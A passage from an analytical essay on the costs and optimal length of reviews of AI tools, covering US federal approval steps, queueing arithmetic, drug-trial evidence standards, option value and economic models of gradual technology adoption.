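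The answer changes more if staff ignore the final decision. The formula assumes that they stop using a tool when the reviewers refuse it. If 40 percent of use continues after a refusal and nobody notices the harm for another six months, the review prevents $54,000 of harm per tool instead of $90,000. With x at zero, the break-even then drops from 2.7 months to 1.6. An employer may gain more from getting staff to comply with refusals, for instance by offering a safe alternative, than from policing use during the wait.

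Shadow use could also give reviewers evidence, because people are already trying the tool on real work. If staff reports of what went wrong raised the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, the break-even in the same example would rise from 2.7 to 3.7 months. Staff will not send those reports if they expect to be punished for using the tool.

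## Where the time goes when a government agency reviews an AI tool

The break-even calculation uses one number, T, for the length of a review. In a US federal agency, T covers several waits in different offices under different officials. Shortening one wait doesn't always bring the tool into use sooner.

Suppose an agency that lends to small businesses wants a cloud-based AI tool that reads loan applications and recommends which ones to approve. The table lists the steps in the review, who decides at each one, and how long each takes where officials have made that public.

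| Step | Who decides | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The office that wants the tool, sometimes with the agency's AI governance board | None |
| Classification as high-impact or not | An agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule | None |
| Purchase | A contracting officer | None |
| Security approval (ATO) | An authorizing official | 210 days on average, two months in some cases |
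| Impact assessment | An official who accepts the risk, after an independent reviewer comments | None |
| Testing | The office that will run the tool | None |
| Public inventory | The chief AI officer | Updated at least once a year |

Agencies can overlap these steps or take them in a different order. OMB gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, 90 days to convene a governance board and a year to put the safeguards in place. It set no time limit for deciding on any one tool.

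### From proposal to purchase

The loan tool starts as an idea in the lending office. Each large agency must have an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or someone of similar rank chairs it, and its members cover budget, law, privacy, civil rights and security. Agencies can decide whether their boards rule on individual proposals.

Some ideas wait here because too few people are free to help with them. Natalie Buda Smith, who directs digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said in October 2026 that its AI experiments often attract more proposals than her staff can support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The library belongs to Congress and falls outside OMB's rules, but an executive agency could easily have the same problem.

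*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, covers 282 uses of generative AI that 11 agencies reported for 2024. For 84 of them, the agency had only written down a need, and another 75 were being bought or built, so more than half had not reached testing. Most of the 282 were new, since the same agencies had reported only 32 a year before. New projects are naturally at an early stage, so tools may not be getting stuck there.

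Classification should be easy for the loan tool. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding a federal loan request, even if a person makes the final decision. An official who decides the tool falls outside the definition has to tell the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time.

Agencies review AI tools in different ways. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* describes the plans they published in 2025. The Transportation Department has a committee on safety, rights and security that advises its chief AI officer. The Energy Department's working group wrote a checklist, and the Labor Department uses an assessment form.

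In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's (SBA) inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency was running a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pilot met the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) definition of high-impact use. SBA managers disagreed, although the software could flag a loan as fraudulent and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud against government services.

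Offices in the same department can also disagree about which tools are high-impact. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, compares two parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked tools as not high-impact whenever their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked such tools as high-impact, while noting that staff did not rely on the output alone.

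Only two of the nearly 450 AI uses at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Across the government, the share was about 12 percent in 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy, also interprets the category narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably not high-impact, while the Office of Management and Budget presumes that pre-employment screening is. Both positions can be right if the software only helps a person who decides on other grounds. But only high-impact tools need the full set of safeguards, so how long a tool waits may depend on which office classified it.

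The lending agency will probably buy its tool. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72 percent of the deployed AI uses whose origin agencies disclosed. Buying can take a long time for reasons unrelated to AI. The federal budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so an agency that did not foresee needing a tool has to wait for the next budget or take money from something else. Price is sometimes no obstacle. In 2025, several leading AI companies offered agencies a year's use of their models for a dollar or less.

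Officials at the VA, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, told GAO that waiting for security authorizations from FedRAMP had delayed their purchases of generative AI. FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. GAO does not report how long the officials waited. The contract can also take time. GSA issued a long-awaited standard clause for AI contracts around the start of October 2026, and *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) describes relief among people who had commented on it, along with worries about how it will work in practice.

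### The authority to operate

The loan tool also needs an ATO. The authorizing official is a senior official who accepts the security risk of running the system. Contractors can do the technical assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University about military software, sets out the process:

1. The team finds an official with authority over that kind of system and time to consider it.
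2. It decides how sensitive the system's data are.
3. It chooses security requirements from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000.
4. It puts them in place and documents them.
5. An assessor checks the system against the documents.
6. The authorizing official decides.
7. The team monitors the system for as long as it runs.

The best-known figure for how long approval takes comes from Tony Brannum, an associate chief information officer at the US Department of Agriculture. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that he put the federal average at 210 days and said his department had cut some approvals to two months. MeriTalk does not explain how the average was calculated.

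Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for data on approval times and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. One reason is that people start counting at different points. Program managers count from the contract award, contractors from the day they learn the requirements, and authorizing officials from the day a complete file arrives. If a team signs a contract in January, gets clear requirements in June, submits a complete file in October and receives its approval in December, the approval took 11 months by the program manager's count, six by the contractor's and two by the authorizing official's. Brannum's 210 days and two months could in principle describe the same case.

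Program managers, contractors and officials told Carroll that the early steps take a disproportionate share of the time when a system needs its first approval. Carroll calls the resulting timeline notional, but other evidence is consistent with it. A cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its own projects and found that some took as long as 36 months. More than half of the 20 lost time waiting for passwords or access to the government's document portals, and unclear or inaccessible requirements contributed to the delay in those that took over a year. One defence program found that some authorizing officials had backlogs of more than a year.

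Most of the time is spent waiting in queues. Carroll illustrates the process with an invented drone program. The assessor has one or two weeks to check it and finishes about a month later. The file then waits for months, comes back because a document is missing, and goes into the queue again. Only the assessor's work and some of the engineering produce evidence about whether the system is secure. A civilian lending agency would have an easier time than this program, which needs approvals from several military services and handles classified data. But civilian agencies report some of the same problems. In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), six agencies and 13 cloud companies described slow replies, a lack of staff and money, and applications with incomplete documents.

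At the event where Brannum spoke, Nick Polk, director of cybersecurity at OMB, said of the ATO process, "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'". Polk wanted officials to decide early, so that a team could either start using its system or find out what was wrong and try again. Carroll's explanation, which is close to Tabarrok's account of the FDA, is that an authorizing official answers for security breaches but not for harm from delays, so asking for one more document is always safe for the official. An early refusal could help the lending office more than an open-ended wait, because the office could fix the problem or choose another tool.

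Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who leads cybersecurity work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, said at the same event that an agency whose ATOs are a bottleneck has a cultural problem. Her institute publishes the catalogue of security requirements and expects agencies to choose the ones that suit each system. Some agencies try to meet them all, even though documenting an irrelevant requirement can't change the authorization decision.

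Brannum credited the two-month approvals to recent policy changes, including a faster FedRAMP process. The newest version, FedRAMP 20x, certified its first company at roughly the old "moderate" level in late 2026 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Carroll warns that nearly all claims of very fast approval come from teams that already had an ATO and had automated their checks, so a small company selling its first loan tool to the government should probably not expect approval in two months.

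The difference matters in the hospital example, where only harm above about $1.5 million a month justified a seven-month wait. For a two-month wait, the threshold is about $420,000, slightly below the $500,000 in the example. Even this comparison overstates the value of the ATO, because the calculation assumes the review catches every kind of harm. An ATO review checks for security weaknesses, so a loan tool that unfairly marked down applicants from one part of the country could easily pass.

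### What OMB requires of high-impact AI

OMB keeps the AI review separate from the ATO, so the lending agency needs two officials, or one official acting twice, to accept two kinds of risk. If the ATO takes seven months and the AI review takes two, an agency waits nine months when it does them one after the other and seven when it starts both at once. In the second case, cutting the AI review to one month would not bring the tool into use any sooner.

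Two of OMB's minimum practices come before use: testing and the impact assessment. Besides the contents that the first section described, the assessment has to include a schedule for repeating it, and a significant change to the tool means a new one. The other five practices apply while the tool is running:

- Staff monitor its performance and look for harm, including harm from updates or new kinds of data.
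- The people who operate it get regular training in how to interpret its output.
- A person oversees it, and where practicable it has a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- People whom its decisions affect can get a timely human review and, where appropriate, appeal.
- Users and the public can send in feedback.

If the tool does not meet these practices, the agency has to stop using it. The chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots and can grant a written waiver of a practice for a particular tool.

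For the loan tool, the lending agency must train loan officers, watch whether refusals rise for one type of applicant, and make sure refused applicants can reach a person. Some of this need not add delay. If the agency already lets applicants appeal, OMB allows it to extend that process to the AI tool.

Getting feedback from the public could take much longer. An agency that wants to survey applicants may need OMB's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to spare the public unnecessary forms. According to Brookings, clearance takes six to nine months, about as long as the average ATO. The agency doesn't have to delay the tool until the survey is ready, but a cautious official might.

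Nobody has published how long the testing or the impact assessment takes. Testing can be quick in some settings. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said in October 2026 that, with AI, his institute now reaches the point of failure within days instead of months. But a research institute can tolerate more failures than an agency deciding who gets a loan.

Agencies put many AI tools into use before finishing the required paperwork. Brookings found that in 2025 more than 85 percent of the high-impact tools in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The IRS, for example, was running high-impact tools before it had finished assessing their impact. In such cases the assessment neither delayed the tool nor prevented any harm in advance. An agency that complains about slow AI reviews should first check whether its tools waited for them.

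The inventory is the last step and does not delay anything, since an agency can add a tool months after starting to use it. In principle, it could show how long reviews take if researchers could follow each tool from one year's list to the next. But many entries have no permanent identifier, so Brookings could match only about 1,000 of the more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 list to uses in the 2024 list.

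### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet OMB's requirements. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The VA had the most to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. These 94 are presumably the same 94 VA tools for which Das and colleagues had found the question about potential impacts blank. They made up at least two-fifths of all the high-impact tools that federal agencies had in use. The VA filled the gaps within a few months, so its staff had either done most of the assessments earlier without publishing them or done about 90 very quickly. The entries alone don't show which.

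Other agencies reduced the work by reclassifying tools, as the Energy Department did with its two Copilot products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI system for managing records as not high-impact. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements, and was left with one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents.

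Some inventories contradicted what agencies told FedScoop. NASA said its one high-impact tool had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring plans were still in progress. The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact tools, but listed no appeal process for either.

Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. FedScoop later reported that DHS published its list in July. The department's high-impact tools include an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

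These agencies arguably had plenty of time. OMB gave them 365 days, and most of the practices dated from the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, so in effect they had two years. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called that "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies". DHS had gone through a 43-day government shutdown the previous autumn, and by the deadline it had been working at reduced strength for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, because everyone knew the date was coming.

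The other possible explanation is that agencies had enough time but too few people. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI posts from the start of 2025 until its report in April 2026. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were on probation when the government began cutting staff, which made them easier to dismiss. Six of the 12 agencies that GAO studied said they had trouble finding or training people with AI expertise. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at USDA, said in October 2026 that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop for AI tasks. He was talking about supervising AI in use, but if he is right, the government probably also lacks people to review the tools.

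All of this evidence for a shortage is indirect, because nobody has compared the number of reviewers with the number of reviews. A simple shortage also doesn't explain which agencies were late. The VA finished documenting its 90 tools. HHS had two high-impact tools and published nothing by the deadline, while NASA and the EPA had one deployed high-impact tool each and still hadn't met every requirement. The late agencies often had the least work, which suggests that the safeguards had low priority there. A small program can also have no qualified reviewer who wasn't involved in developing the tool, and extra notice doesn't help with that.

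Canadian departments have a harder time escaping a review by relabelling a tool. Since 2019, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required a department to fill in a scored questionnaire before it uses software to make or support decisions about people. The score puts the system into one of four levels. A qualified expert must review any system at the second level or above. At the third and fourth levels a person must make the final decision, and the fourth also requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

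Canadian departments answer their own questionnaires, so they can understate a risk. But they have to publish the results, which lets outsiders see why a system was assigned its level. The U.S. Energy Department's inventory shows little beyond the fact that the label changed. Canada is no more open than the United States about timing, because its published assessments don't show how many days a department spent on them.

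### Why a busy office becomes a slow one

Queues help explain how both readings of the April deadline could be right. Suppose a review office can finish 10 cases a month. If eight arrive in a typical month, a case takes half a month on average from arrival to decision. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two months, and if 9.9 arrive, it takes ten months. The formula is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

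with capacity and arrivals both in cases per month.

Cases wait in all three examples, even though the office has enough capacity, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the unused hours for a busy week. The closer the office is to full capacity, the fewer quiet weeks it has for clearing its backlog.

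Suppose a cases arrive each month and the office has capacity for m. Over a long period, the office goes from n cases to n + 1 as often as it goes from n + 1 back to n, so the share of time with n + 1 cases is a/m times the share with n cases. Since the shares sum to 1, the office holds a/(m − a) cases on average. If each case stays W months on average, the office also holds a × W cases on average, so W = 1/(m − a).

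| Cases arriving per month | Average cases in the office | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 months |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 months |

In each row, the review itself takes a tenth of a month, or about three days, so at 9.5 arrivals a month, 95 percent of the two months is queue time. Making reviewers work a little faster helps mainly by shortening the queue.

These figures assume that cases arrive at random, that reviews vary widely in length and that staff take cases in order. If every review took the same time, the average at 9.5 arrivals a month would be about one month instead of two. The ten-month figure is an average over a very long period. An office that started with no backlog and received 9.9 cases a month would have roughly a dozen in hand after a year, and a new case would then take a little over a month. Few offices keep the same workload long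 enough to reach ten months.

Losing staff can produce long waits much sooner. If the office with 9.5 arrivals a month loses 4 percent of its capacity, its long-run average wait rises from two months to ten. If its capacity falls to nine cases a month, the average wait never stabilizes, and the backlog grows by half a case a month until someone adds staff or turns cases away.

A shared deadline delays reviews more than random arrivals do, because it brings many cases at once. Suppose the office has to assess 90 tools that are already in use, as the VA did. If nothing else came in, it would need nine months. But with eight new proposals a month, it has only two reviews a month to spare, and the 90 would take almost four years. To finish within the two years from March 2024, it would have needed nearly four to spare. Two years' notice can therefore be more than enough for one office and too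 little for another with the same backlog, and an agency can't tell which applies without counting its arrivals and its capacity.

Exempting cases from review shortens the average time considerably when the office is near capacity. If a fifth of the 9.5 monthly cases no longer need a review, 7.6 remain, and the average time drops from two months to about 0.4. That assumes the exempted cases take as much work as the others, but an agency would more likely exempt the simple ones. If those took half as long as the average case, the office's workload would fall by only a tenth, and the average time would be about 0.8 months.

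Adding reviewers can also pay for itself. In the hospital example, each month of waiting costs $38,000 per tool in lost benefit. An office that receives 9.5 tools a month and can review 10 holds 19 on average, so the waiting costs about $722,000 a month. Raising its capacity to 11 reviews a month cuts the average time a tool spends there to two-thirds of a month and the cost to about $241,000, a saving of about $481,000 a month. The reviewers would then be idle about 14 percent of the time, and a manager who looked only at how busy they were might cut the new post.

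## Deciding how much evidence is worth waiting for

The break-even delay is only an upper limit, because the benefit lost during a review that long equals the harm the review prevents. The best review stops when another month of checking would prevent less harm than the benefit people would lose in that month.

### The best length of a review

The hospital example gave reviewers a fixed catch rate, however long they took. In practice they tend to find the obvious faults first, and later weeks turn up less. Suppose the catch rate after T months is

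d(T) = 0.8(1 − e^(−0.5T))

On this invented curve, reviewers catch 31 percent of harmful tools after one month, 51 percent after two and 76 percent after six, and they never catch more than 80 percent. The best length is the one at which

q·h·L·d′(T) = (1 − q)·b

The left side is the harm that one more month of review would prevent, where d′(T) is how fast the catch rate is rising (here 0.4e^(−0.5T)). The right side is the benefit lost in that month. In the hospital example, the left side starts at $60,000 a month and falls, while the right side stays at $38,000. The two are equal at about 0.9 months, which is the best review length. If harm takes 24 months to notice instead of six, the left side starts at $240,000 a month and the best length is about 3.7 months.

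| Length of review | Harmful tools caught | Benefit lost per tool | Net gain if harm takes 6 months to notice | Net gain if it takes 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 months | 29% | $34,000 | $9,000 | $140,000 |
| 2 months | 51% | $76,000 | about zero | $227,000 |
| 3.7 months | 67% | $141,000 | −$39,000 | $264,000 |
| 12 months | 80% | $456,000 | −$336,000 | $23,000 |

The bottom right figure is the worrying one. A year-long review of tools whose harm stays hidden for two years passes the break-even test because it is better than no review, but it wastes $241,000 per tool compared with stopping at 3.7 months.

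Doubling the monthly harm adds only about 1.4 months to the best length on this curve, whereas it doubled the original break-even delay. The number of users doesn't change the best length, because b and h both grow in proportion to it. Having more users justifies adding reviewers, who can find the same faults sooner, but not waiting longer.

Queue time does not change how much checking is worth doing, but it can make the whole review pointless. A 0.9-month review gains about $9,300 per tool, and waiting a little over a week for it to start would cancel that gain.

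The rule fails when evidence arrives all at once. A reviewer who applied it month by month would never start a three-month test that gives no result until its last day, because the first month adds no evidence. The right comparison is between the whole test and no test. If the test catches 60 percent of harmful tools, it costs $114,000 in lost benefit and prevents $90,000 of harm when harm takes six months to notice, or $360,000 when it takes 24 months.

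An organisation that plants faulty tools in its queue, as suggested earlier, can estimate its own curve by recording the day reviewers find each fault.

### One standard of proof for every disease

Drug regulators fix the error rates they will tolerate, and the size of the trial follows from those rates. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead start from the costs of the errors and use them to set both the error rates and the number of patients. Their method, a Bayesian decision analysis, weighs each possible outcome by how likely it seemed beforehand.

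1. A trial gives the drug to n patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to n others. The drug either works by a set amount or does nothing and has side effects, and the two are equally likely at the start.
2. The result is a score. A useless drug scores zero on average, and an effective one scores higher the more patients the trial has. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a threshold.
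3. Approving a useless drug costs 0.07 per patient on a scale where 1 is death. That figure comes from national data on the harm that medical treatment does.
4. Refusing an effective drug costs the severity of the disease, which is deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus people living with the disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
5. The trial has costs of its own. A useless drug harms the n patients who take it. An effective drug reaches everybody later, and each extra patient per group adds 0.004 percent of the cost of refusing the drug altogether.
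6. The best design is the combination of n and threshold with the lowest average cost.

If s is the average score of an effective drug and the two kinds of drug are equally likely, the best threshold is

s/2 − ln(cost of refusal ÷ cost of false approval)/s

If approving a useless drug and refusing an effective one do equal harm, the threshold is halfway between the two drugs' average scores. For pancreatic cancer, a useless drug averages 0 and an effective one about 2.8, so halfway is 1.4. But refusing an effective drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6. A useless drug exceeds 0.6 by chance 28 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the usual threshold of 1.96.

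| Best trial for | Severity | Patients per group | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Usual standard, for comparison | | 1,345 | 2.5% | 90.0% |

By this analysis, a single standard makes pancreatic cancer patients wait for evidence that isn't worth the delay, while prostate cancer patients get drugs that were approved on too little evidence. But under the looser standard, about 22 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless, compared with about 3 percent under the usual standard.

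The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the drug's initial chance of working is 60 percent instead of 50, the best tolerance for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If only one drug in three works, the same formulas give about 13 percent.

The assumed harm of refusing a drug matters even more. Step 4 counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of refusal, as though the drug would have cured it, and few cancer drugs do. If an effective drug relieved a tenth of the burden, the formulas would give a best tolerance of about 3.6 percent, close to the usual standard. The model also assumes that nobody ever discovers that an approved drug is useless, which overstates the harm of approving it and makes the best tolerance too low. It gives every drug the same side effects, which could make the tolerance too high or too low, although Montazerhodjat and Lo say that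 a regulator could replace the 0.07 with evidence from the drug's earlier trials.

So the argument for different standards holds up better than the figure of 27.9 percent. The 2019 version of the paper, which Montazerhodjat and Lo wrote with Leah Isakov, gives an optimum of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. These ranges understate the uncertainty, since changing the prior or the harm assigned to refusal moves the optimum much further.

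Someone also has to judge how bad each error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, perhaps with doctors, companies and officials, advise the FDA on this. The FDA would still make the decisions.

The FDA has since moved part of the way, issuing draft guidance in January 2026 on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, called the prior. According to Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek's *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the main change is that the FDA no longer insists on the usual limit on false approvals when a company brings substantial earlier evidence. The company can propose another test of success, including one based on risks and benefits. The old limit still applies when the prior carries no real information.

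A company could exploit this by choosing a flattering prior. Gelman and colleagues want every company to state its prior plainly, show how much it affects the result, and agree with the FDA on the test of success before the trial. They think the guidance handles the prior well but gives less concrete advice on the test of success. The guidance is written for companies, so it does not commit the FDA to weighing its own two errors in the way Montazerhodjat and Lo propose.

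Earlier evidence can make some waiting unnecessary. In February 2026 an FDA official refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with the high-dose vaccines that older adults can get. The agency reversed the decision after a week. Gelman and colleagues argue that existing flu vaccine trials provide enough information to estimate the benefit for older adults without a new trial.

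OMB's high-impact label also sets different standards for different AI tools, but it has only two levels. The label depends on what a tool could do to people, not on how badly they need it, so two tools with the same risks get the same safeguards even if one replaces a good service and the other provides a service where there was none.

### When waiting has a value

Option value is what an organisation gains by waiting for more information before making a choice that is hard to reverse. Suppose a hospital group could replace its records system with one built on AI. The new system has a 70 percent chance of working, which would bring a gain of $2 million. If it fails, the group loses $3 million, because the old system is gone by then. Switching now is worth $500,000 on average.

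Another hospital already runs the new system and will publish its results in six months. Waiting for them reduces the gain by $400,000, to $1.6 million, but lets the group switch only if the system works. That plan has an expected value of 0.7 × $1.6 million, or $1.12 million, so the option to wait is worth $620,000.

Switching now becomes better than waiting if either of two facts changes. If no other hospital uses the system, the group would learn nothing by waiting six months and would lose $280,000. If the group can return to the old system for $300,000, switching now is worth $1.31 million. The group should therefore be willing to pay up to $190,000 to keep the old system in working order. Being able to switch back this way often costs less than delaying.

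*Technology Speed Limits* adds another reason to go slowly. People may use the time to build defences against a danger as well as to measure it. That reason also depends on what happens during the wait. If nobody works on the defences, the danger stays the same.

Watching others adopt a tool may teach less than it seems to. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models of people who decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose each hospital runs a private test of a tool, and the test is right 60 percent of the time. If the first two hospitals adopt the tool, the third should adopt it even if its own test went badly, because two apparent successes outweigh one failure. Every later hospital is in the same position, so its own test no longer affects its decision. In the simplest version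 of the model, the hospitals copy the wrong choice about 37 percent of the time, hardly better than the 40 percent error rate for a hospital that relies on its own test.

If hospitals published their test results as well as their decisions, hospitals deciding later would almost certainly decide correctly. An agency that consults the US federal inventories often sees only that another agency uses a tool, which is weaker evidence than test results.

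Waiting also keeps options open only for the institution making the decision. A developer can't take back an AI model's weights after publishing them, which is a reason to wait, but others can find substitutes in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses illustrative rates at which well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders after 1.43. At those rates, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have an equivalent model after a year. These figures alone don't make release the better choice, since release would also help casual attackers who could never have found a substitute.

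### Deploy, pilot or wait

AI tools improve so quickly that a buyer has a reason to wait even when a tool is safe. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy today's AI, pay for a small pilot, or wait. Better models arrive in the next period, but nobody knows in advance how much better they will be.

A company that deploys pays a large cost it can't recover and starts earning at once. Its system gains only a fraction of the later improvement, which Tewari calls ρ. The fraction is high if the company can swap in a new model easily and low if it built everything around the old one. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it teaches staff skills that make a later deployment more valuable, and the company can still decide not to deploy.

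With an AI index of 1 today and an expected 1.8 next period, one set of invented figures gives these values:

| Share of later improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The pilot costs 0.12 in these units and would still be better than waiting if it cost up to about 0.22. Greater uncertainty about the next models makes both the pilot and the wait more attractive, since the company can decline to deploy if those models are disappointing. Faster expected progress can also make both more attractive, so a company may reasonably put off deployment because it expects AI to become more useful.

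Reviews can make an approved tool hard to change. Under OMB's rules, a significant change to a high-impact tool needs a new impact assessment. If each assessment takes months, the agency captures little of the benefit of later improvements to the tool, as though ρ were low. An agency could raise ρ by making the second assessment much quicker than the first.

Tewari's model leaves out harm, so it can't show when a pilot is safe enough to run. It also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. A pilot whose lessons apply only to one vendor's current product would have almost no value in the model, however well it went. Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, describes the figures as illustrations, not estimates.

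### Learning before proceeding, or on the way

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a laboratory building very powerful AI should stop and do safety research, and when it should keep going and do the research along the way. An extra month of pause is worth taking when

m × A > w

Here m is the monthly rate at which research reduces the later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger from the systems that keep running during the month. The rule has the same form as the one for the best length of a review. In both, another month is worthwhile if what is learned, multiplied by the harm that knowledge applies to, exceeds the loss from waiting.

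Gan takes the figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month race to very advanced AI carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's units that is a total danger of 1.386. Research reduces the danger ahead at a continuous rate of 0.086 a month, which removes 8.3 percent over a full month. While the laboratory waits, the first systems add only 0.002 a month to the danger. A pause at the start therefore reduces the danger by a net 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 a month. This benefit shrinks as the laboratory advances, because less danger remains ahead and the running systems are more dangerous. After month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

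A year-long pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the computers that would have built stronger systems do safety research instead. Pausing later is better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons go out of date, the best time to start is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. With only one of those two changes, starting later gains almost nothing.

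The research rate of 0.086 a month is the weak point. Gan back-calculated it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a year's delay with outside safety checks would cut the risk to 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and if the rate is zero, a pause only adds exposure. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The variable w counts only danger, so it leaves out the benefits customers lose during a pause.

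For an ordinary workplace tool under review, w would be the harm from people using it without approval. If nobody is using the tool yet, w is zero, and the only loss from learning first is the benefit the tool would have provided in the meantime.

### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) makes an economic case for gradually adopting a promising but possibly dangerous technology. In their model, the technology raises growth and could spread to every sector of the economy. It may also cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors already using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the technology starts with a 20 percent chance of being the disastrous kind, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, that chance falls to about 13 percent after ten years without one, 8 percent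 after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

Sectors that could do the least damage should adopt the new technology first, and others should follow as the chance of a disaster falls. In the worked example, a disaster causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't return to the old technology. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

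If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in the model because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because most of the gains then lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

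Companies ignore part of the harm they cause to others, so without regulation they adopt new technology too early. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, since the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and holding back the rest until a set date.

In the model, news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people learn something by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that have adopted the technology, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

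Suppose the technology brings $1 of benefit per period and, if harmful, also does $4 of damage, and people value the second period at 90 percent of the first. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table applies Gans's payoffs to these figures.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first step if adoption can be undone | Best first step if it can't |
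|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere |
| 20% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in about 69% of uses |
| 27% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in about 45% of uses |
| 35% | Adopt everywhere | Don't adopt |
| 45% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

When adoption can be undone, adopting early to learn about harm is worth an expected loss in the first period, as long as the chance of harm is no more than 39 percent. (The formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 61 percent.) When adoption can't be undone, a moderate risk justifies partial adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend something similar, but in Gans's model partial adoption also produces evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, but leave the question to later work.

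In a separate paper, Gans argues that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. But liability depends on victims being able to trace the harm to its cause, and a welfare applicant or a family reported to a hotline usually can't do that when a biased score harms them.

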